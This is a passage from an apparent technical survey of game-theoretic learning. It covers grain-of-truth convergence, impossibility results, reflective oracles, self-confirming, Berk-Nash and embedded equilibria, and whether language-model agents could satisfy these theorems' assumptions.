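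3. This limits the player's total error. A standard measure of the error in a forecast is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the forecast. By step 2, the divergences over all rounds add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$ on average. A forecast that is wrong by $\delta$ about the probability of some event has a divergence of at least $2\delta^2$, so the expected number of rounds with an error above $\delta$ is at most $\ln(1/w)/(2\delta^2)$.
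4. The player also needs accurate forecasts of later rounds. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 implies that, with a grain of truth, its forecasts of the entire future become accurate with probability 1.
5. Each player best responds to a nearly accurate forecast of play, but it may still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Two players who always cooperate never find out how the other would react to a defection.
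6. Now imagine changing the strategies so that, if a player deviates, the others react as that player expected. Actual play stays the same, and no player can gain much by deviating, because the reactions it expected are now real. The new strategies are an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the players behave almost exactly as they would in it.

If $w$ is 1/1,000, a player makes errors above 0.1 in at most 345 rounds on average. If it spreads its belief evenly over all strategies that take 1,000 bits to describe, $w$ is $2^{-1000}$ and the bound rises to about 35,000 rounds. These rounds can come late, because a player can predict well for a long time before the opponent first does something that distinguishes two hypotheses.

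### Why a grain of truth is hard to achieve

Whether a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth depends on which strategy its opponent finds best, and that depends on the opponent's own beliefs. Someone who designs both players can choose their beliefs so that each contains a grain of truth. The economist John Nachbar argued in 1997 and 2005 that, without a common designer, giving positive probability to a large and varied set of strategies tends to fail, because the best responses to such beliefs usually lie outside the set.

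*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates the problem with matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Suppose each player believes that the other plays heads with some fixed probability, considers every probability equally likely at first, and cares only about the current round. If the matching player has seen six heads in ten rounds, it expects heads with probability 7/12 and plays heads for certain. If its opponent has seen four heads in ten, it expects heads with probability 5/12 and also plays heads for certain, because it wants to differ. As play continues, each player chooses heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Neither plays heads with a fixed probability, so neither player's true strategy is among those its opponent considered.

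Moving to a larger set doesn't necessarily help. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise Nachbar's result, no set of strategies can have all of the following properties in games like matching pennies:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the others.
- **Symmetry:** the set still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that uses only actions to which the original gives more than some minimum probability.
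- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

To see the conflict, suppose the matching player has a best response in the set. A player who randomises optimally must be indifferent between the actions it uses, so by purity the set also contains a deterministic best response, $D$. By symmetry, the set contains an opposing strategy that, after each history, plays the opposite side of the coin from the one $D$ would play. Against this opponent, $D$ loses every round. But the matching player can learn to predict any strategy in the set, so it could soon win every round, which means $D$ is not a best response.

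Including every possible strategy does not solve the problem. There are uncountably many strategies, as Wyeth and colleagues note, and no probability distribution can give each of them a positive probability.

### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Nachbar's result concerns the sets of strategies that a player might believe an opponent is using. Foster and Young found an obstacle that does not depend on the players' beliefs or how they learn.

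They replace the money in matching pennies with prizes. If both players choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A chooses heads and B tails, A buys B a coke, and if A chooses tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes these prizes. The players play once a day, and for the moment each cares only about that day's prize.

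After ten days, A notices that B has been alternating and predicts that B will play tails, so A will play tails for certain. If B predicts A well, B expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Whenever both players choose a side for certain, at least one of them would have chosen differently with an accurate prediction. So both can predict well only if at least one randomises.

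But a rational player randomises only if it is exactly indifferent. Suppose B values buying a cone at −1, drinking a coke at 1.1, eating chips at 1.3 and buying a shake at −1.2. B is then indifferent only if it expects A to play heads with probability 25/46, or about 0.5435. It strictly prefers one side at 0.54 and the other at 0.55. B's prediction depends only on its initial beliefs and the ten days of play. Ten days of play can produce only finitely many records, so B's initial beliefs allow only finitely many predictions. If B's tastes were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any of these predictions would make B exactly indifferent is zero. The economist James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future, and Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead.

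In Foster and Young's general model, nature adds a small random amount to every payoff once, before the first round. Each player learns its own payoffs, knows the distribution of the others' payoffs, and sees all actions. A player learns to predict if the average squared difference between its forecasts and the opponent's true probabilities goes to zero. This standard is lenient because it allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare. Foster and Young nevertheless describe games in which, with probability 1, some player never learns to predict, whatever beliefs the players start with. Play also stays away from equilibrium in a substantial share of rounds.

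Foster and Young point out that in matching pennies, when each player best responds to the past frequencies of the other's choices, the players' average frequencies converge to the mixed equilibrium, even though neither ever plays it. Observing that two agents each choose heads half the time is therefore not evidence that they predict each other or that they are safe from exploitation.

The result depends on exact optimisation. A player willing to give up 0.001 per round could randomise whenever two actions are almost equally good, so the payoffs would not have to satisfy an equation exactly. Trained networks usually output probabilities, so many of them do randomise in such cases. But near-indifference alone doesn't make a player choose the right probabilities, because it could also keep playing heads for certain and lose no more than 0.001 per round by its own estimate.

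### Accuracy only along the path of play

Thomas Norman replied to Nachbar in 2022 that players need accurate predictions only along the play that their own optimal choices produce, not after every possible history. For example, two players who cooperate forever in the prisoner's dilemma never need to learn what the other would do after a defection.

Norman also identified games, called MM* games, in which even this weaker requirement conflicts with a varied set of strategies. The conflict arises if the most a player can guarantee itself with a single fixed action is less than the lowest payoff to which its opponents can hold it when it knows their action probabilities and best responds. Nachbar had also used this condition.

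In matching pennies, either side of the coin can lose, so a fixed action guarantees only −1. An opponent who chooses each side with probability 1/2 holds a well-informed player to 0, and no other strategy can hold the player lower. Since −1 is less than 0, matching pennies is an MM* game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting guarantees 1, and an opponent who always defects can hold the player to 1. These two payoffs are equal, so the prisoner's dilemma is not an MM* game.

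Nachbar's argument depends on the gap between the two payoffs. An opponent that can anticipate a deterministic strategy can hold the player using it to the guaranteed payoff, while a player who predicts its opponent well can earn at least the other payoff. If the two differ, a deterministic player could earn more by predicting better. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects could not earn more against an opponent who also always defects.

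The gap also appears in games without conflict. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. A driver who picks a fixed side is guaranteed only 0, but an opponent who chooses at random can hold the driver's expected payoff only to 1/2. The drivers can still learn to coordinate if both happen to start with narrow beliefs that favour the left, because they will then drive on the left and be right about each other. The impossibility result applies to players whose beliefs cover a wide range of strategies.

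### Agents that share an oracle

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a very large set of strategies that contains its own best responses. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later proved in full that the set solves Kalai and Lehrer's problem.

If two players are computer programs and each tries to predict the other by running its code, player 1 simulates player 2, which simulates player 1, and so on without end. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program would do without running it. A player gives the oracle a program's description, an input and a number $p$, and asks whether the program would output a certain action with a probability above $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability equals $p$, it may answer at random.

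These programs can also query the oracle, even about themselves. For example, a program might ask whether it will output heads with probability above 1/2, then output tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. The random answer has the same role as the vertical segment in the first section, which joined two best responses so that the graph could not jump over the diagonal.

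The set consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Programs can be listed one after another, so a player can give each a positive probability. To choose between heads and tails, it estimates the values $V_H$ and $V_T$ of the two actions under its beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then describes a program that outputs heads with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(V_H - V_T + 1),$$

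and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. The answer is yes if heads is better and no if tails is better. If the two are equally good, the oracle's random answer makes the choice. A program with access to the oracle can carry out this whole procedure, so the player's best response is in the set.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to any repeated game whose payoffs a computer can calculate. In matching pennies, players that give future payoffs very little weight end up choosing each side about half the time. Their choices are random because the oracle's answers are random, not because the players intend to randomise.

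Nachbar's impossibility result does not apply because the set of strategies lacks purity, meaning that some random strategies in the set have no deterministic counterpart there. Wyeth and colleagues construct one such strategy. It goes through a list of all programs and, in round $t$, queries the oracle about what program $t$ would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic program therefore differs from it in some round. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because it requires payoffs that can be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has some freedom in how it treats programs that never finish, and this influences the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

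Wyeth and colleagues also consider players that do not know the game, or even that they have opponents. A player that always acts optimally under its current beliefs can fail here, because it may consider exploration too dangerous and never discover its mistake. Their players use Thompson sampling instead. Each draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response goes to 1.

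Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a computer can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, but we can't tell how close any guess is. For example, a computer can guess whether a program ever stops by running it, answering "no" while it runs, and switching to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but no general method can tell us whether a "no" is final. With an ordinary computable number, by contrast, we can compute ten decimal places and know they are correct.

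A practical agent has to act by a deadline, so it cannot wait for guesses that may still change to settle. It would also have to spread its beliefs over every possible program. Even a close approximation would still need the other main assumption, that all players consult the same oracle and so resolve every tie and every unfinished computation consistently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a shared culture.

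### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose the best option, but language models normally draw their outputs at random. A theorem from March 2026 extends Kalai and Lehrer's result to agents that randomly draw one hypothesis about the opponent from their current beliefs, then best respond as if it were certain.

This can be costly while the agent is unsure. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with maximising is at most the probability that two independent draws would give different hypotheses,

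$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the current probability of hypothesis $k$. For the prisoner's dilemma beliefs of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, the bound is 0.62. For beliefs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.04. If beliefs settle on a single hypothesis, sampling and maximising become almost the same.

The theorem therefore needs assumptions that make beliefs settle. The agent considers a finite set of opponent strategies that includes the true one. The average KL divergence between each wrong strategy's predictions and the true probabilities must also stay above some positive number along the actual path of play. If an opponent cooperates 95 percent of the time, an agent that starts undecided between 95 and 5 percent needs about two rounds on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the true rate. If it starts undecided between 95 and 90 percent, it needs about 276.

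If these assumptions hold for every player, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The theorem assumes a grain of truth but does not show how to obtain one. According to Norman's argument, a varied menu can provide one more easily outside MM* games, so the prisoner's dilemma is a more promising application than matching pennies.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, sampling makes the menu harder to get right. Suppose both players start with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 on the three strategies above. Maximisers with these beliefs cooperate forever. Samplers draw a new hypothesis every round. A sampler defects in round 1 if it draws "always defect", so both cooperate with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$. In rounds 2 and 3 it defects if it draws "two rounds", so both cooperate with probability $0.625^2 \approx 0.39$ in each. Both players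 therefore cooperate in all three rounds only about 10 percent of the time. The theorem also does not apply to samplers, because their actual strategy is not on the menu. To include it, the designer would need a menu that contains the behaviour of agents who sample from that same menu.

One version of the assumptions makes this impossible in many games. It requires every strategy on the menu, including the true one, to give each action at least some minimum probability $\nu$ after every history. But once an agent's beliefs have settled, it plays only best responses, so it can keep giving every action a probability of at least $\nu$ only if all actions are equally good, which they are not in the prisoner's dilemma when the opponent always defects. Agents that make occasional random mistakes would satisfy the minimum, but they would keep losing a little payoff forever and reach equilibrium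 only up to that loss. Another version of the theorem instead assumes that beliefs settle on hypotheses that lead to the same response. This version also covers strategies that can never be told apart, such as two that differ only in how they react to a defection that never happens.

A simpler kind of agent predicts the opponent's single most likely next action and best responds to it. If all players do this and learn to predict each other, they eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game in every round. This cannot happen in matching pennies, because these agents act deterministically and the game has no deterministic equilibrium, so at least one player must fail to learn to predict the other. The theorem's assumption of accurate prediction can therefore hold only in games that have a deterministic equilibrium.

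### Which assumptions a trained model could meet

Language models give every possible output a positive probability, at least before any filtering, but this does not guarantee that their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Suppose an agent is convinced that its opponent plays heads half the time, and the opponent actually plays heads 60 percent of the time. The agent gives every finite sequence of heads and tails a positive probability, but it never corrects its forecast. After 1,000 rounds, the probability it gave to the actual record is typically about half a billion times smaller than the true probability, and the ratio of the first to the second keeps shrinking. Kalai and Lehrer's argument requires this ratio to stay above a fixed $w$. A model that lacks a suitable hypothesis can have beliefs that never become correct.

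A developer can easily write a finite menu of opponent strategies. Simulations of the sampling rule with language models asked the model to choose a label from such a list, and a program then compared possible responses by playing them out. If the developer also controls the opponents, the list can include their actual strategies. An agent that meets strangers can't be sure of this, and a strategy set by billions of weights is unlikely to match any entry exactly. A near match may still be useful for prediction, but the theorem does not cover it. Separation also depends on the opponents, because many different strategies look the same as long as everyone cooperates.

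Researchers have found that language models can learn from examples in their prompts in a roughly Bayesian way when the source of the examples does not change, so Bayesian updating is a reasonable approximation for some models. However, the proof requires an agent to keep all the evidence, and a model with a limited context window loses the early rounds. Unless it keeps a summary that preserves what those rounds showed about the opponent, it can make the same mistake repeatedly, and the bound of $\ln(1/w)$ on its total error no longer holds.

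Choosing a best response is harder than predicting the next action. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model that correctly predicts that the other player will cooperate next round may still have to work out whether defecting now would end cooperation for good. Kalai and Lehrer's players make this calculation perfectly, and the sampling agents must make it perfectly for the hypothesis they draw. A trained model that plans only a few rounds ahead could predict play perfectly and still defect when it should not.

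The opponent must also follow one fixed rule from the first round. A language model with frozen weights and a fixed prompt does this, even if it adapts to what it sees. If its developer replaces it with a new version during the game, the rule includes the developer's decision. The other player would then have needed to give positive probability to that replacement and to the new model's behaviour before the game began.

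## Proofs about agents whose beliefs stay wrong or include themselves

The players in the previous section learn to predict the play that happens, but may never learn how others would react to a move that nobody makes. Some learners do worse because none of the models they consider fits what they see. Behaviour can still settle in both cases, and economists have defined equilibria that describe where it settles. A more recent definition covers agents that also predict their own actions and can therefore treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents.

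### False beliefs that play never tests

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play. Beliefs about play off the path can be wrong, because no player ever sees anything that contradicts them.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, suppose that both players cooperate whatever happens, but each believes that the other would punish a single defection by defecting forever. Cooperating is worth 30 in total, and each player expects only 14 from defecting, so neither ever defects. In fact neither would punish a defection, so a player who always defected would earn 5 per round, or 50 in total.

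These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, but they produce the same behaviour as a Nash equilibrium in which both players would punish defection.

*Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, by Kalai and Lehrer, defines a similar state for games that are repeated forever. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for actual play. If every player sees every action, play in a subjective equilibrium approximates play in some Nash equilibrium, as in the example.

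Self-confirming equilibria can also produce behaviour that no Nash equilibrium produces. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, list four causes. Two players may disagree about how a third would react, or a player may believe that its opponents' reactions are correlated. Players may be wrong about chance events. Different agents who play the same role may also hold different beliefs, so that some avoid an action because they wrongly expect a bad response, while others predict the response correctly and choose it. This last case could easily arise among separately trained AI agents.

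Experiments can correct a false belief. Patient players experiment more because they put more weight on the future benefits of what they learn, and Fudenberg and Levine report that enough experimentation rules out non-Nash outcomes. Reasoning about the other players' incentives can also help. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter equilibrium concept for players who reason this way.

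Small experiments can also mislead. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine, an investor has two units to place in two countries. A unit produces a total benefit of 3 if the country grants the investor a monopoly and 4 if it insists on competition, but the investor's share is 2 under monopoly and 1 under competition. An international agency has both countries grant monopolies because it believes the investor would otherwise stay away. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other, which seems to confirm the belief. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both and each unit would produce 4 instead of 3, but the agency can't discover this by changing the policy in one country at a time.

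### Players who do not know their payoffs

The close link between subjective and Nash equilibria holds when players know their own payoffs and see every action. *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) also covers players without this information, including a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds.

Suppose one machine always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with probability 0.7, but the gambler only knows that this probability is either 0.7 or 0.3, and gives the higher value a 60 percent chance. A gambler who cares only about the current round starts with the uncertain machine, because its expected payoff is 0.54. If the first try fails, the expected payoff drops to 0.46, and the gambler switches to the safe machine forever. The gambler may also switch after a later run of failures, so the total probability of giving up on the better machine is 3/7. The initial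 beliefs contained a grain of truth, and nothing that happens afterwards contradicts them.

In such settings, subjective equilibrium rules out very little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective equilibrium. Each player only has to believe that any departure from its policy would end in catastrophe. Predicting what such agents will do therefore requires knowing their initial beliefs or how they explore.

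### Learning when every available model is wrong

A player may also lack any correct model. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, 2016) covers this case. "Berk" is the statistician Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that when every hypothesis is false, Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the ones closest to the truth.

Let $\sigma$ be the strategies that all players use, and $\sigma_i(a)$ the probability that player $i$ takes action $a$. After each action the player sees an outcome $y$, whose true probability is $Q_\sigma(y \mid a)$. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives it probability $Q_\theta(y \mid a)$. Leaving out any private information the player has before acting, the distance between the model and the truth is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

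$$K_i(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_a \sigma_i(a) \sum_y Q_\sigma(y \mid a)\,\ln\frac{Q_\sigma(y \mid a)}{Q_\theta(y \mid a)}.$$

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's belief gives weight only to models that minimise this distance, and their strategy is a best response to that belief. The factor $\sigma_i(a)$ weights a model's errors about each action by the probability that the player takes it, so errors about actions the player never takes don't add to the distance.

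A program sells a product at a price of 1 or 2. Customers buy 90 percent of the time at the low price and 30 percent at the high price, so the low price earns 0.9 on average and the high price 0.6. In all of the program's models, the higher price lowers the chance of a sale by 40 percentage points, from $\theta$ to $\theta - 0.4$. The program only has to estimate $\theta$, and it prefers the high price if $\theta$ is above 0.8.

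If the program always charges the low price, it estimates $\theta = 0.9$, which makes the high price appear more profitable. If it always charges the high price, it estimates $\theta = 0.7$, which makes the low price appear more profitable. The Berk-Nash equilibrium is to charge the high price 60 percent of the time. The best-fitting $\theta$ is then exactly 0.8, and both prices appear to earn 0.8. The program actually earns 0.72, and would earn 0.9 if it always charged the low price. Its sales figures never match its model's predictions at either price, but no other value of $\theta$ fits them better.

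Esponda and Pouzo proved that a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many actions and outcomes, under three assumptions about the models. The set of parameters must be compact, predictions must vary continuously with the parameters, and arbitrarily close to every model there must be one that gives positive probability to everything that can happen. The set of models does not have to be convex. The best responses to a given belief form a convex set, as do the beliefs that, for a given profile, put weight only on best-fitting models. Kakutani's theorem therefore applies to profiles and beliefs together.

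Their results on learning are more limited. They add small random shocks to the payoffs, so that behaviour can converge even when the limit is a mixture. If behaviour converges and the best-fitting models agree about the actions players take, the limit is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Conversely, players can reach any equilibrium of the game with shocks if they start from suitable beliefs and may make mistakes that die out over time. Neither result guarantees convergence. Without shocks, the pricing program switches between its two prices forever, and only the overall frequencies approach 40 and 60 percent.

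### Neural networks with many equally good fits

Training a network to predict outcomes usually means minimising cross-entropy loss, which differs from $K_i$ only by an amount that does not depend on the weights. Networks satisfy Esponda and Pouzo's assumptions about models if their weights are bounded and their outputs are smooth and give every outcome some probability. But a large network can usually fit the same data with many different weights.

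Some of these fits agree about everything the agent has seen but differ about the rest. Suppose the pricing program uses a network that can set the two sales probabilities independently, and it has only ever charged the high price. Every fit correctly predicts a 30 percent chance of a sale at that price, but the prediction for the low price depends on the initial weights and the training method. If that prediction is below 60 percent, the program never tries the low price. The more flexible model no longer contradicts the data the program sees, but it leaves the program in a self-confirming equilibrium that earns 0.6 instead of 0.9.

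Other hypotheses fit equally well but make different predictions about what the agent does see. Suppose an opponent plays heads half the time, and a Bayesian player considers only the hypotheses 40 percent and 60 percent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a random walk without drift, and the player keeps switching forever between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack proved in 2021 that a single learner can settle on an action only if every best-fitting hypothesis would justify it.

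A trained network normally holds one setting of its weights rather than a probability distribution over settings, so an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose each player in matching pennies considers only two hypotheses, that the other plays heads 40 percent of the time or 60 percent. There is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which each player gives both hypotheses equal weight and plays heads half the time. But a player that must choose one hypothesis always has a unique best response, so it never randomises, and no equilibrium exists. The existence proof relies on mixing beliefs, just as Nash's proof relies on mixing strategies. Gradient descent may also stop at a fit that is only locally best, which Berk-Nash equilibrium does not cover.

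### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents discussed so far treat their own policy as separate from the world they are learning about. Meulemans and colleagues study "embedded Bayesian agents". Each of such an agent's hypotheses is a complete "universe" that describes the agent's own behaviour together with everything else. The agent updates its beliefs using both its own actions and its observations as evidence.

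In a repeated game, the players choose independently within each universe, but an agent that is unsure which universe it is in can learn about the others from its own choice. If it gives weight to universes in which its opponent runs the same program, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the opponent will cooperate too. An embedded best response is a policy that earns the most when the agent predicts the others' actions conditional on its own.

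In an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to that agent's beliefs, which give every event in the course of play a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents converge to such equilibria in repeated games with known payoffs and visible actions. For any $\varepsilon$, there is a time after which they play one with probability above $1-\varepsilon$. The agents' beliefs must give positive probability to the true universe, which contains the agents themselves, and to every possible history. The paper uses a relative of the reflective oracles from the previous section to construct beliefs with this larger grain of truth, so real computers cannot carry out this construction either.

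Each agent can still have its own beliefs about what would follow from an action it never takes. An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom by giving all agents one distribution $q$ over possible universes. Agents use actual play to predict the results of actions they take, and $q$ to predict the results of other actions. Each policy must be an embedded best response to these predictions. A Nash equilibrium meets this definition if the others' policies are held fixed under $q$. If all agents in the convergence theorem have the same beliefs about joint play, their behaviour approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

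### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues apply this to two copies of one agent that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other gets 0. The agents do not know that they are copies. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to its opponent having exactly its own policy, and the remaining probability to the opponent's policy being an independent draw from a list of deterministic policies.

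Let $p$ be the current probability that the opponent is a copy, and $c$ the chance that an independent opponent cooperates. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2p + 2c(1-p), \qquad \text{defect: } p + (1+2c)(1-p).$$

Cooperation is better exactly when $p$ is above 1/2, whatever $c$ is.

The two agents always make the same choice, and this gradually raises $p$. A copy matches automatically, while an independent opponent would have to produce the same record by coincidence. If $m$ is the prior probability that a policy drawn from the list produces the record so far, then

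$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m}.$$

Suppose 20 percent of the prior weight is on policies that keep defecting as long as both players do. The other 80 percent is on policies that eventually cooperate even if both players have defected until then. Half of that 80 percent is on policies that cooperate in round 1, a quarter is on policies that first cooperate in round 2, and so on, halving each round.

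| Rounds of joint defection | $m$ | $p$ if $\alpha = 0.3$ | $p$ if $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Very many | 0.2 | (both now cooperate) | 0.36 |

With $\alpha = 0.3$, both agents defect twice and then cooperate forever, while with $\alpha = 0.1$ they always defect. The threshold here is $\alpha = 1/6$, and in general it is $m_\infty/(1+m_\infty)$, where $m_\infty$ is the weight on policies that never stop defecting. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, so the initial belief in similarity determines which one occurs.

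Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ on grounds of simplicity, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones. However, cooperation is fragile in this example. All the policies are deterministic, so after one accidental defection both agents know they are not following the same policy, $p$ falls to 0, and they defect from then on. Agents whose beliefs allowed for noisy copies would be more forgiving.

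### Is a choice evidence about someone else's choice?

Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating with a copy is rational. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. The agent's choice does not affect the copy's, and defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever the copy does, so the theory recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the payoff the agent should expect given that it takes that action. This is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the theory recommends cooperating.

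Defenders of the evidential view argue that an exact copy in the same situation cannot choose differently, so a payoff of 3 was never available. Agents who reason this way also earn more when they meet their copies. A causal theorist can reply that they earn more because their opponents cooperate, not because they themselves do, and that defecting against such an opponent would have earned even more. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should hold the copy's choice fixed when it imagines choosing differently. Standard game theory holds it fixed, so mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

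Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential view, partly because it allows more cooperation and partly because today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason makes it plausible that AI systems built on such models could reason evidentially, but doesn't show that they should.

One copy's choice is also weaker evidence about the other's when the copies randomise. Suppose two instances of a language model share an unknown probability of cooperating, with every value equally likely, and sample their outputs separately. The second instance then cooperates with probability 2/3 if the first cooperates and 1/3 if the first defects. Cooperating earns 1.33 on average and defecting earns 1.67, so even an evidential reasoner defects. Once the shared probability is known, one instance's choice gives no further evidence about the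 other's.

### Sets of beliefs instead of one

Another response to the grain-of-truth problem is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In infra-Bayesianism, an approach developed by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and others, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, so it can specify some aspects of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set.

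Suppose the matching player in matching pennies believes only that its opponent plays heads between 40 and 60 percent of the time. Always playing heads could lose 0.2 per round on average, while an even mixture guarantees an average of 0. This player therefore randomises on purpose, unlike the Bayesian players in the previous section. If the range is 55 to 65 percent, always playing heads guarantees an average of at least 0.1 and is the better choice.

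Caution can greatly reduce an agent's payoff in other games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose the set contains an opponent who always defects and one who cooperates until the first defection. Defecting from the start guarantees 10, the most that any strategy can guarantee. Against the cooperative opponent, it earns 14, while cooperating would have earned 30.

One proposed test for infra-Bayesian agents is a mortal population game. Each role in the game has a large population, and every round draws one player at random from each. Players survive a round with probability $\gamma$, and newcomers with no memories replace those who die. Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to infinite-dimensional spaces, shows that some distribution of memories across the populations stays constant from round to round. In that state, each player faces independent draws from the same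 distribution, so even a player who only counts past moves can learn to best respond. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, inexperienced players become rare and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 10 percent of players have seen fewer than ten rounds.

This existence result doesn't require infra-Bayesian beliefs, and it doesn't establish whether populations that start elsewhere will reach such a state. The claim that infra-Bayesian agents would converge to equilibrium more reliably than Bayesian ones is still a conjecture.

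### Telling a subjective equilibrium from a Nash equilibrium

Watching play is not enough to tell the two apart, because both can produce the same record. The two pairs of cooperators at the start of this section, for example, would look identical for any number of rounds. To distinguish them, an observer has to find out what would happen after an action that the players avoid.

A developer with access to the agents can save their state, force one to defect, and compare the other's reaction with what the first agent predicted. Cooperation collapses as predicted in one pair but continues in the other, which reveals the false belief. The same test cannot settle the dispute about twins. If one copy is forced to defect, the other will still cooperate in that round, but an evidential reasoner can object that a forced move is not a choice and so provides no evidence.

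An observer with enough data on how people respond to different actions can also estimate how much each player loses compared with playing a best response. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish knowing losses, which a player could recognise from what it has seen, from unknowing losses, which it could discover only by experimenting. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In laboratory data, the proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the knowing losses of those who refused offers. Large unknowing losses suggest that false beliefs are sustaining the outcome.

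The difference matters once conditions change, for example when one cooperator defects by accident. If both really punish defection, cooperation ends and each earns 1 per round. If neither does, the one who defected learns that defection goes unpunished and can keep defecting, earning 5 per round while the other gets nothing.

A deliberate change of policy can go wrong in a similar way. In another example from Fudenberg and Levine, a peasant can eat some seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. A ruler takes 1 unit of the harvest in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war comes half the time. The peasant plants, because planting leaves 1.5 on average after tax. An adviser sees from the records that high taxes raise 4 and low taxes raise 1, and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then eats the seed, and revenue falls from an average of 2.5 to zero.

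The ruler will soon notice this mistake, because acting on the false belief produces evidence against it. But a player who avoids a good action because of a false belief gets no such evidence, and can stay wrong until an accident or experiment tests the belief.

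## Proofs about where learning dynamics go

The equilibria in the previous section are states in which learning can stop, but a learning rule does not necessarily reach one. The most general positive result on whether it does concerns regret. A player has vanishing regret if its average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the others do. Several simple rules, including gradient steps that shrink over time, achieve this when a player's payoff is concave in its own strategy.

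If every player in a finite game has vanishing regret, the frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this a folk result in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (2020).

Two-player zero-sum games allow a stronger conclusion. Let $u$ be player 1's payoff, $V$ its average over the rounds played, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the players' average strategies, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ their average regrets. If each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, then

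$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) \le V + r_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \min_y u(\bar x,y) \ge V - r_2.$$

The gap between the maximum and the minimum is therefore at most $r_1 + r_2$. If both average regrets are 0.01, each average strategy has an exploitability of at most 0.02. As the regrets approach zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

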